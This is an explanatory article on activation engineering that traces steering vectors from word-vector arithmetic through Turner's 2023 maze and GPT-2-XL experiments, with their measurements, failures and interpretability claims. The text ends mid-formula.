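# Activation Engineering: Its Origins in Turner's 2023 Work and Its Relation to Mechanistic Interpretability

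## What is activation engineering, and what does mechanistic interpretability try to do?

Activation engineering is a family of methods for changing a neural network's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The network's weights, which are set during training, stay the same. In the most common version, a researcher finds a vector (a list of numbers) associated with some property of text, such as a cheerful tone, and adds it to the network's activations as the network produces its output. The term dates from May 2023. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, define it as modifying activations at inference time, when a finished model is in use, to control the model's output. "Activation steering" means much the same thing. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and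 Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, prefer "representation engineering", a broader term that also covers methods that edit the weights.

Mechanistic interpretability, a field related to activation engineering, tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations of its parts. Researchers take a trained network apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them. Both fields work on trained networks and share several tools, so it is easy to mistake one kind of result for the other.

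### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns language models built as transformers, the design behind nearly all current chatbots. Given some text, a transformer computes a probability for every possible next piece. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, divides the process into five steps. First, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an identifying number. In Braun's example, "cat" becomes 1777. Second, a lookup table turns each number into a vector, called the token's embedding. Third, a stack of layers transforms the vectors in turn. Fourth, the model uses the last vector to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Fifth, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

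A network's weights are the entries of its lookup table and of the matrices inside its layers. GPT-2-XL, the model in Turner and colleagues' early experiments, has about 1.5 billion of them, and they are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes by applying those weights to a particular input, so they vary with the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input, while activation engineering leaves both alone and changes the activations directly.

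The activations that matter most here are those of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2-XL it is 1,600 numbers long. Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result for layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

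h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of attention in layer ℓ) + (output of the MLP in layer ℓ)

Attention heads and MLPs add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so at any depth the vector at a position equals the original embedding plus everything they have added so far.

### Adding and removing a direction

This additive structure makes steering simple to carry out. If each layer does its work by adding vectors to the stream, a researcher can add one more. Where h is the activation at some layer and token position, the intervention replaces it with

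h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, and the coefficient α sets the strength and sign of its effect, so a negative α steers the model in the opposite direction. The vector often comes from a contrast pair, two inputs that differ mainly in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at the chosen layer, and subtracts one from the other. When the model processes a new prompt, the researcher adds the scaled vector at that layer and leaves the weights unchanged. Attention heads in later layers can carry the effect to later positions, so a vector added only to the prompt may still affect a whole paragraph of output.

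A second operation deletes a direction. Let u be a unit vector, meaning one of length 1; dividing v by its own length gives the unit vector that points the same way. The dot product h·u (multiply matching entries, then sum) measures how far h extends along u. Removal subtracts exactly that much:

h − (h·u)u

Removing an activation's component along u leaves a vector at right angles to u. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while the change from removal depends on the size of the activation's component along u. If an activation has no such component, removal leaves it unchanged.

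Three-number vectors are enough to see both at work. Take

h = (2, 1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

and suppose that something further on takes a linear readout of h, a weighted sum of its entries, with the weights w = (1, 2, −1). The score before any intervention is 1×2 + 2×1 − 1×3 = 1. Adding v with coefficient 2 gives

h + 2v = (3.2, 2.6, 3)

and the score becomes 3.2 + 5.2 − 3 = 5.4. There is a shorter way to the same number. The readout of v by itself is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so each unit of coefficient adds 2.2 to the score, and two units add 4.4. This v happens to have length 1 already, so it can also play the part of u. The component of h along it is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, removal leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), and the score drops to −3.4.

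The last step of a real transformer is close to such a readout. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row of weights, and its score is the sum of the final vector's entries weighted by that row. The model exponentiates these scores to get probabilities, so if w were the row for "please" and all other tokens' scores stayed the same, a rise of 4.4 would multiply the odds of "please" as the next token by about 81. But steering usually takes place many layers earlier, and because the layers in between are not linear, doubling α there may not double the effect.

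### The tools of explanation

Steering with a single vector makes most sense if concepts correspond to linear directions in activation space. A concept such as French text would then shift the model's activations in a particular direction, and more of the concept would shift them further. Adding the direction should strengthen the concept, and the activations' dot product with the direction should measure it. The weak form of this hypothesis covers only some concepts. Braun considers the strong form, which covers all or nearly all concepts, almost certainly false for transformers. Such a direction will generally combine many entries of the residual stream, since nothing in the architecture makes individual entries special.

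A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They might collect activations from a thousand French and a thousand English sentences and fit a weighted sum that tells the two apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the language, but the model's later layers may not use it.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If patching in one activation from a run about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris", that activation carries information that the answer depends on. The rest of the network ran normally, so the patch must have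 caused the change.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues use the induction circuit as their running example. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model with this circuit predicts C. One attention head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C holds the information "preceded by B". When the model reaches the second B, another head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of C. In a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour.

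A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on another model's activations. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary that has many more features than the activation has entries. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately while using few features at once. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active to work out what it might represent. They hypothesise that a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries, and hope the dictionary can separate them. A feature's direction can also serve as a steering vector.

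### Two aims

Activation engineering tries to change a model's behaviour, while mechanistic interpretability tries to explain it. An activation engineering project succeeds if the steered model does what its users want and still writes well. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding more practically, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They describe reverse engineering, one main route to that knowledge, as decomposing the network, proposing a function for each component, and checking the proposals.

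Explanation needs interventions as much as control does, since watching activations reveals only what goes along with what. A researcher who suspects that a direction stands for French may add it to the stream and see whether the output turns French. An engineer who wants French output may do precisely the same thing. The arithmetic is identical, and the difference lies in what each of them goes on to conclude. (Whether steering therefore belongs to mechanistic interpretability or competes with it is in dispute.)

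### Three claims about one vector

A successful steering experiment can prompt three different conclusions. The control claim is that the intervention changes behaviour as intended, without unacceptable loss of fluency, accuracy or anything else the user cares about. The representation claim is that the model encodes the concept along the steering direction and uses that encoding in unsteered runs. The mechanism claim is that identified components produce the behaviour in a known way, as the two kinds of head do in the induction circuit. Barez and colleagues consider evidence that an intervention changes a behaviour much weaker than evidence that identifies the mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal of harmful requests as its example. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses,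 one may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is the refusal mechanism.

A hypothetical example shows how much the claims can differ. An engineer wants a customer-service model to write more politely. She uses a search program to try vectors at a middle layer and keeps the first one that works, v. On several hundred new prompts, human raters find the steered replies clearly more polite than the unsteered ones, and the steered replies are just as accurate and fluent. The control claim therefore holds for prompts of this kind at this coefficient.

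Suppose that the model in this invented example represents politeness along a direction p, and that v, which is perpendicular to p, represents business correspondence. Business letters in the training data were nearly always polite, so steering the model along v makes its replies polite. When the unsteered model writes a warm, considerate text message to a friend, its activations have a large component along p and almost none along v, and removing the v component leaves the message just as considerate. In this case, the claim "v is the model's representation of politeness" is false, even though every rating the engineer collected is correct.

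The same problem arises in the three-number example. The vector (1.6, −1.2, −3) is at right angles to v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and more than three times as long, but its readout is the same as v's: 1.6 − 2.4 + 3 = 2.2. Adding it with coefficient 2 therefore also raises the score from 1 to 5.4. The score alone cannot distinguish the two vectors or show which of them, if either, the model uses.

The mechanism claim fails too. The engineer cannot name one attention head or MLP that responds to v, and if she guessed that later layers read politeness from v and use it to determine the wording, she would be wrong. Even if the search had found p itself, making the representation claim true, she would still not know which components write to p when a prompt calls for courtesy, which ones read from it, or what steps turn "send the form" into "could you please send the form". To find out, she would have to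 patch activations and trace the circuit, since better politeness ratings would not show this.

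## Where did the idea come from?

The arithmetic behind steering is about ten years older than the name "activation engineering". Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained networks to represent each word as a vector, only by predicting nearby words, and found that the differences between these vectors had meanings. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the best-known example: take the vector for "King", subtract "Man", add "Woman", and the closest word vector is "Queen". In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word. The difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" works as a rough "capital of" vector that one can add to the vectors for other countries.

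These sums only pick words from a list. To change a network's output, someone had to add such a vector partway through its computation and let it finish.

### Smile vectors

Inspired by Mikolov's result, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, tried the same arithmetic on a network that generates faces. The network's encoder compresses a picture into a "latent" vector, and its decoder turns that vector back into a picture. They trained it on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs with labels for 40 attributes such as eyeglasses. To get an eyeglasses vector, they averaged the latent vectors of all the faces with glasses and subtracted the average of all those without. When they added this vector to the latent vector of a new face, the decoder drew the face with glasses. They warned that the method would have trouble with attributes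 that often occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, ran into this trouble with a "smile vector" computed in the same way. Removing a person's smile also made the face more masculine. The cause was the data, in which women smiled more often than men. By White's counts, men made up 17 of the 48 percent of photographs with smiles (about 35 percent of them) and 25 of the 52 percent without (about 48 percent). Suppose that smiling shifts the latent vector by s, that being male shifts it by m, and that the two shifts simply add up. The difference of the averages is then

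s + (0.35 − 0.48)m = s − 0.13m

Subtracting this vector removes a smile and also makes the face look slightly more male. White fixed this by duplicating photographs until men were equally common in both groups, which makes the m terms cancel.

A vector for blurriness had a similar fault. Subtracting it sharpened pictures but also brightened them, apparently because the people who labelled CelebA were more likely to call dark pictures blurry. White then took ordinary photographs, blurred copies of them with a filter, and subtracted one average from the other. The two sets differed only in blur, and the new vector sharpened pictures without brightening them. White also used the smile vector to score faces, by taking its dot product with each face's latent vector. A classifier based on that score correctly classified about 87 percent of faces with one model and 68 percent with another.

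### Steering a frozen language model

GPT-style language models have no single latent vector for a whole text, so it was less obvious where to intervene. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) changed the keys and values, the vectors that attention heads store for earlier tokens and use in computing the next one. They paired a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a small attribute model, either a list of words on some topic or a one-layer classifier. Before each new token, their system calculates how to change the stored vectors to raise the text's score under the attribute model, and takes 3 to 10 small steps in that direction. Given the opening "The potato" and a target of negative sentiment, it wrote "The potato is a pretty bad idea." Unchecked, these changes soon ruin the text, so the system also penalises departures from GPT-2's ordinary predictions.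 The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it computes a new change for every token and so yields no vector that can be reused.

The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They tested whether adding one vector could make a frozen GPT-2 produce a particular sentence. They started with a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust it in many small steps, making the sentence as probable as possible. Adding the vector in the middle of the 12-layer model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target text. Adding it at the embedding layer scored only 34, and adding it just before the output scored 7.

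An optimiser with 768 numbers to adjust may well find a vector unlike anything the model computes on its own, so this result mainly shows that the model's output can be controlled. In the same paper, Subramani and colleagues ran an experiment closer to later practice. They found steering vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and added multiples of the difference to the steering vectors of new sentences. A multiple of 1.0 left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, while 1.5 made the desserts "very tasty". Larger multiples often made the model repeat itself.

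Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, applied learned vectors to facts. Their method, REMEDI, changes the activation of one token, such as a person's name, at one layer:

new activation = h_entity + W·h_attribute + b

Here h_attribute is the model's own encoding of a phrase such as "plays the oboe". REMEDI learns the matrix W and the vector b from examples in which the edit should make a certain continuation likely. It trains them on the model's output because a probe may find information that the model never uses. In one test, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was given a sentence from a biography and had to rank the person's occupation first among 28. REMEDI raised its accuracy from 55 to 71 percent. Without the sentence, the edit raised accuracy from 5 to 66 percent.

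The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda got a related result in early 2023 with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that others had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nanda fitted linear probes that read the state of each square from the activations. When he shifted the activations along the probes' directions, as if a piece had changed colour, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board. Interest in such directions was spreading at the time. The forum LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Activation Engineering*, lists a December 2022 post on extracting causal directions from language models' activations.

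### Why Turner's team studied a maze

Alex Turner, who led the later work on GPT-2-XL, came to study activations through shard theory, which Turner helped to develop. The theory holds that training tends to give an agent several goals, or "shards", and that the context determines which of them are active. If that is right, a network's activations hold the information about which goal is active at a given moment, whereas the goals themselves are built into its weights. Editing activations might therefore switch an agent from one goal to another without retraining, provided that training had already produced both.

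A maze-solving network trained by Lauro Langosco and colleagues was a convenient test. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the network as having 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by combining neighbouring patches. At each step, the network receives a small picture of the whole maze and either moves a mouse up, down, left or right or keeps it in place. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes still headed for the top right, an example of what they call goal misgeneralization.

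They looked at about 5,000 mazes containing a "decision square", where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. Always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. An ideal maze solver would consider only the number of steps, so the influence of straight-line distance suggested a goal that becomes active when cheese is visibly near, much as shard theory would predict. But the evidence for this is modest, and the researchers themselves are cautious about it. Removing straight-line distance to the cheese from the model lowers its accuracy only to 81.7 percent.

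### The cheese vector

The team published its first results on LessWrong on 11 March 2023. In the central experiment, the researchers ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square both times. They recorded all 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through the network and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese. They then subtracted the resulting "cheese vector" from the activations at that layer on every step the mouse took.

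The mouse now mostly ignored the cheese. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent instead, so the effect depended on the particular direction.

At the starting square, the result follows from algebra, because subtracting the difference from the with-cheese activations leaves exactly the without-cheese activations. Turner points out that this no longer holds once the mouse has moved, because the activations change but the vector doesn't. The edit still worked throughout the maze, which was a real finding about the network.

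Adding the vector did not increase cheese-seeking. This is evidence against the idea that the vector represents a general desire for cheese, since adding it should then strengthen that desire. Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one location. Mini and colleagues found considerable support for this. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two tiles of its original position, and in several mazes subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. In a few mazes the effects differed, so Grietzer's explanation is a good approximation but incomplete.

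The effect also appeared in other networks. Langosco's team had trained 15 agents, varying the size of the top-right area where the cheese was placed. Turner had given an 80 percent chance that the technique would clearly work on at least half of the other 14. It worked on every agent that ever went out of its way for cheese, although less cleanly on some.

### The top-right vector

Turner looked for a second vector after a colleague expressed scepticism. If the method was as general as Turner hoped, it should yield more than one vector in the maze setting, but earlier attempts to find another had failed. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze had an open path to that corner. Turner opened such a path in a maze, recorded the activations, and subtracted them from the activations for the original maze. He gave this first idea a 30 percent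 chance of success, and it worked.

Adding the top-right vector sent the mouse to the extreme top right in mazes where it would normally have stopped short. In one maze, a coefficient of 0.5 had a minor effect and a coefficient of 1 had a strong one, but at 20 the mouse tended to move down or left wherever it was. Subtracting the vector did not drive the mouse away from the corner, and Turner could not explain why. The vector often transferred between mazes, although one taken from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

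Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. This fits the theory of switchable goals better than the cheese vector does. But the two mazes also differed in their walls, so the vector might just encode that a path to the corner exists.

### From a vector to a single activation

The team also used the cheese vector to decide where to look inside the network. The activations at that layer form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Grietzer went through the channels that the cheese vector affected and found that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team inspected all 128 channels and found 11 whose values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

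To test whether the network used these channels to locate the cheese, Mini and colleagues patched in the 11 channels' activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should affect the network's moves when the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze and have no effect when it is in the same place. Over 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases with the cheese in a different place and in 11 percent with it in the same place, so the channels also carry some other information. The average change in the probabilities of all moves across the maze differed less between the two conditions (1.26 against 0.88 percent), which Mini and colleagues thought was a weak result for a hypothesis that was entirely correct.

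The team then used the channels to redirect the mouse. They changed one activation out of 32,768, in channel 55 at the grid position corresponding to a chosen spot in the maze. They set it to +5.5 and let the network finish its computation. The mouse often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path. This gives a typical probability per step, so that long and short paths are comparable. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The difference compounds over a path. Over ten steps, 0.647 per step gives about a 1.3 percent chance of reaching the target without a wrong move, and 0.695 gives about 2.6 percent. Targets far from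 the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese that the team had not identified. In the terms of the previous section, the maze work supports a control claim with known limits. It also gives fairly good evidence for a representation claim about where the cheese is, because the patching test used activations that the network had produced. The mechanism claim remains incomplete because the researchers had not worked out how later layers turn these channels into a choice of direction.

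### The bet on language models

These results led Turner to propose the much broader "algebraic value-editing conjecture", under which equally simple subtractions could deeply change model properties that matter for safety. For example, one might run a language model on prompts that invite nice and not-nice replies, take the difference in activations as a "niceness vector", and add it to the model's activations from then on. Turner compared this to recording someone's brain activity at home with and without the smell of a donut, then adding the difference to their brain activity at work to make them want donuts.

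He first put the probability that the method could quickly change such tendencies in language models at 60 percent. He lowered it to 35 percent on 4 March 2023, after other maze vectors had failed, and raised it to 65 percent five days later. The maze experiments supported the conjecture only indirectly, since their clearest success probably worked by hiding an object from the network. The team then experimented on GPT-2-XL and published the results on 13 May.

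### Who was first?

In their GPT-2-XL work, Turner and colleagues acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream. They claimed to be the first to do so without using optimisation to find the vectors.

Earlier methods relied on optimisation or training. Dathathri and colleagues ran an optimisation for every token, Hernandez and colleagues trained the matrix that produced their edits, and Nanda's directions came from trained probes. The closest precedent, a sentiment experiment by Subramani and colleagues, also subtracted one average vector from another in a language model, but they had used gradient descent to produce each of the vectors they averaged. Jack Merullo and colleagues did something similar in parallel work in 2023. They took the vector that one layer of a language model adds when it turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", added it in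 an unrelated context, and got "Beijing" from "China". Inference-Time Intervention, another influential steering method, followed in June.

Larsen and colleagues had computed attribute vectors by plain subtraction in 2015 and used them to change a generator's output, so the idea was not new outside language models. Turner and colleagues cited that work and showed that the difference in activations between two ordinary runs of a language model, on prompts as short as "Love" and "Hate", could be enough to steer it. Such a vector is quick to compute because it requires no optimisation. Success is also more informative, because no search has shaped the vector to produce the desired output.

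## What did the 2023 experiments on GPT-2-XL do, and what did their authors claim?

GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI built in 2019, was already old and small when Turner's team began to steer it. It only continues whatever text it receives, and it often drifts into nonsense even without steering. The results below are therefore of historical interest and provide little evidence of how well steering controls a present-day chatbot. But the work gave the field its name, and later methods built on the team's technique.

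In May 2023, the team defined "activation engineering" broadly enough to include switching off an attention head. Turner dropped the earlier phrase "algebraic value editing" because he agreed with a reader that it was pretentious to talk about editing a model's values when nobody knew what they were. The team called its own technique "activation addition", later shortened to ActAdd.

### The recipe

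The best-known example steers with "Love" minus "Hate", before layer 6, with a coefficient of 5. It works as follows.

1. Make the two prompts equally long. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "Love" whole but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the researchers pad "Love" with a space. The software also puts a special marker in front of every text, which makes three tokens each.
2. Run the model on each prompt and store the residual stream just before layer 6.
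3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position. At the first position the result is zero, because GPT-2 only looks backwards and both texts begin with the same marker.
4. Multiply the differences by 5.
5. Start running the model on a new prompt, such as "I hate you because". Just before layer 6, add the two remaining vectors to the stream at "I" and "hate", then let the model finish.

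An ActAdd "steering vector" is thus really a short row of vectors, one for each token of the contrast pair.

The edit does not change the stream at "because", the position from which the model computes its first new word, so attention heads in layer 6 and above have to carry the effect there. Leaving the last position unedited is useful because adding a vector there can break the grammar. The team added a "wedding" vector at the front, middle or end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and sampled 100 continuations for each. The average number of wedding words rose from 0.70 to 0.81 to 0.87, but adding the vector at the end made the output ungrammatical. With a stronger vector there, the most likely words after "said" included "party", "ceremony" and "dress". A reader pointed out that these words naturally follow "wedding". The model was therefore computing at that position much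 as if "wedding" stood there.

### The examples and how the team chose them

Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, adding a vector from "Bush did 9/11 because" minus blank spaces before layer 23 made the model write that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison. A vector from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" made it write that the tower's visitors go to the Vatican, although slight variations on that pair worked much less well.

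Some effects were oddly literal. The team tried to keep the model off the subject of injuries with the vector for "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" minus "I talk about people getting hurt". Given a prompt about a rock flying towards a child who could not get out of the way, the steered model continued that the rock "was never talked about". The vector had put words from the contrast pair into the story without making the model avoid the subject.

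The researchers said that these samples are the best of a larger set. For most demonstrations, they generated three pairs of steered and unsteered continuations and printed the most striking pair. For the opening "I hate you because" example, they chose from 30 to find a striking one without profanity. With 30 tries, even an effect that appears in only one continuation in ten has about a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once. Of the 12 vectors they thought showed a distinct ability, they left out one with unimpressive results.

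The larger gap is that Turner and colleagues tried contrast pairs, layers and coefficients until something worked, and they give no full count of the attempts. The examples show that good vectors exist for GPT-2-XL, but not how often a new pair would succeed. The team was more careful with the sampling settings, which it fixed in advance. It also had an outside researcher choose settings independently and found that the examples worked with those too.

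### Measuring the wedding vector

To avoid relying only on sample text, the team measured how a vector changes the model's predictions. Most of these measurements used one simple vector, " weddings" minus a space, with a coefficient of 1.

The first measurement looked at a single prompt, "I'm excited because I'm going to a", with the vector added before layer 16. "Wedding" became the likeliest next word, while "game", "show" and "conference" lost probability. The team summed up the change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Each token contributes

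P_steered × ln(P_steered / P_normal)

"Wedding" contributed 0.781, about as much as a word would if its probability rose from 3.4 to 34 percent. The next largest contribution was 0.024, from "br", the first piece of "bridal", so on this prompt, at least, the vector had little effect beyond the intended one.

The second measurement covered more text. Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts a passage:

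perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. The team had GPT-4 write summaries of recent trends in the wedding industry and in the shipping industry, then split them into sentences. It divided GPT-2-XL's perplexity with the vector by its perplexity without it, so a ratio below 1 means that steering improved prediction.

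The vector's effect depended heavily on the layer. Adding it before any layer except the first improved predictions on the wedding sentences. Adding it before layer 9 or any earlier layer also made the shipping sentences less probable, which the team took as a sign of damage. Between layers 10 and 17, it improved predictions on the wedding sentences without making the shipping sentences less probable. A description of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread showed the same pattern as the shipping sentences. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to do harm. Many of the printed examples used larger coefficients, and the researchers accepted that some of these had probably degraded the model.

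A vector for negative sentiment had a less specific effect. The team subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations for a space from its activations for " worst", then added the difference while the model processed reviews of a Las Vegas buffet. Negative reviews became more probable, as intended, but so did neutral and positive ones, by smaller amounts. The vector apparently also encoded the style of restaurant reviews.

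In August 2023 the team released a preprint with three larger tests. The first used 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Half of the documents contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". The wedding vector improved predictions where such words were common and left unrelated text about as predictable as before. The second test counted wedding words in 200 continuations for each layer. Over 90 percent of continuations contained a wedding word at the best layer, against about 2 percent without steering. The third used ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 simple factual sentences with a word to fill in. The right word was among the model's top guesses about as often with the vector as without it.

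Taken together, these results are a little less impressive than they are separately, because the strongest control and the fewest side effects may not be available at the same setting. The 90 percent figure comes from layer 6, which is in the range where steering damaged unrelated text in the May tests. The paper's evidence that steering does no harm comes from the wedding vector's standard setting, layer 16.

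### Is a steering vector just an extra word?

A sceptic could say that the whole technique is a roundabout form of prompting. Perhaps adding the activations for "weddings" has the same effect as typing "weddings" at the start of the text. The team compared the two directly, with these perplexity ratios:

| Sentences about | Steering at layer 16 | Typing "weddings" first |
|---|---|---|
| Weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
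| Shipping | 0.994 | 1.132 |

A ratio of 0.875 means the typical probability of each token rose by about 14 percent, while 1.132 means it fell by about 12 percent. The two interventions improved predictions about weddings about equally, but only the typed word hurt predictions about shipping. Turner and colleagues conclude that steering works at least partly by a different mechanism from typing the word.

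That conclusion is fair, but the table does not show that steering beats prompting. The researchers noted that no prompt engineer would simply put "weddings" in front of a text. The 1.132 also does not necessarily indicate damage, because a reader who sees the word "weddings" has good reason to be surprised by a sentence about container ships.

The team ran a second test to find where in the network the vector's effect comes from. "Anger" minus "Calm", recorded and added before layer 20 with a coefficient of 10, made GPT-2-XL's output abusive. To check whether the words' embeddings alone could produce this effect, the team added the difference between the two embeddings before layer 20 instead. The continuations were barely angrier than normal, if at all.

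Activations recorded before layer 2 worked better, producing insults in some samples and "you're a nice person" in others. Early activations are smaller, so the researchers multiplied these by about 2.9 to match the size of the layer-20 vector. Scaling improved the results, but the activations still worked less well than the ordinary vector. The layers between 2 and 20 must therefore add something that matters for anger.

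These transplants rule out only the simplest version of the sceptic's idea. The ordinary vector at layer 20 already contains the results of the model's earlier processing of the word "Anger". It might still affect later tokens much as a word in the prompt would. The "party" and "dress" continuations suggest that something like this happens at the altered positions.

### Does the direction matter, or only the size of the push?

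ActAdd makes large changes to the model's activations. With a coefficient of 1, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is about as long as the activations it is added to, and with a coefficient of 10 it is nearly ten times as long. GPT-2 rescales the stream to a fixed length before each attention layer and each MLP, so with a coefficient of 10, about 10/11 of the input to the next layer comes from the steering vector and 1/11 from the prompt at the positions where the vector is added. The team was surprised that the model produced any coherent text.

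As a control, Turner and his colleagues replaced the anger vector with a random vector of the same magnitude. At a coefficient of 1, the continuations looked ordinary. At the equivalent of 10, they changed noticeably (the model began to call Shrek "she") but stayed about as coherent as unsteered text. Across dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did. The angry output therefore depends on the vector's direction, not just its magnitude.

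The random vector is only a modest control, because random numbers are unlike anything GPT-2-XL normally computes. A vector made from the difference between two unrelated but sensible prompts would have been a harder test. The team did try one vector made from gibberish text, and at a coefficient of 1,000 the model produced keyboard mashing.

### What failed

The failures are more informative than the best examples about how well anyone understood the method in 2023.

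The researchers spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French. Subtracting the activations for "My name is" from those for "Je m'appelle" gave a vector that produced English sentences in which "appelle" was a mare or a donkey. A reader then found a cruder method for the smallest GPT-2. The reader took English sentences, switched each to its French translation partway through, added the activations of these hybrids and subtracted those of the English originals. When Turner tried this at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL, the model soon switched to French, though the French was incoherent. Failing to find a vector is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

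Steering also failed to make the model follow conditional instructions, though it could make the model mention some of the content of a contrast pair. The team built a vector from a sentence in which the speaker promises to scream after the word "goose". Given a prompt about geese in New York, the steered model wrote a garbled passage about dying.

The team also reported that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" gave rather unloving results. In one example they printed, adding "Love" minus a space at layer 10 led to a string of insults. However, a reader who ran a small blind comparison preferred plain "Love" for lovingness 15 times and the pair 12 times, and the two tied on coherence. Turner replied that the team had based its preference for pairs on other prompts.

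Large coefficients had unpredictable effects. "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at 2,000, while a vector from two sentences about weddings made the output unreadable at 100. Rescaling explains why the anger vector still worked at 2,000. If a vector is about as long as the stream, it makes up roughly 99 percent of the total at a coefficient of 100 and 99.95 percent at 2,000, so raising the coefficient further hardly changes what later layers receive. Rescaling doesn't explain why the wedding vector failed at 100, and the team said it didn't know the reason. Small changes to the prompts could matter just as much. Lower-case "anger" minus "calm" had little effect, even though it was about as long as the capitalised version.

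One likely cause of such quirks is that each vector came from a single pair of prompts, so it also reflected any other differences between them. The team had not yet tried averaging over several pairs, as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues later did in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

### The claims about interpretability

The team drew three conclusions about how GPT-2-XL works inside. The main one was that the model represents features such as love or anger as linear directions. If f stands for the layers before the edit and g for the rest, then the model's normal output on a text x is g(f(x)), and the steered output, with coefficient α, is

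g(f(x) + α[f(Love) − f(Hate)])

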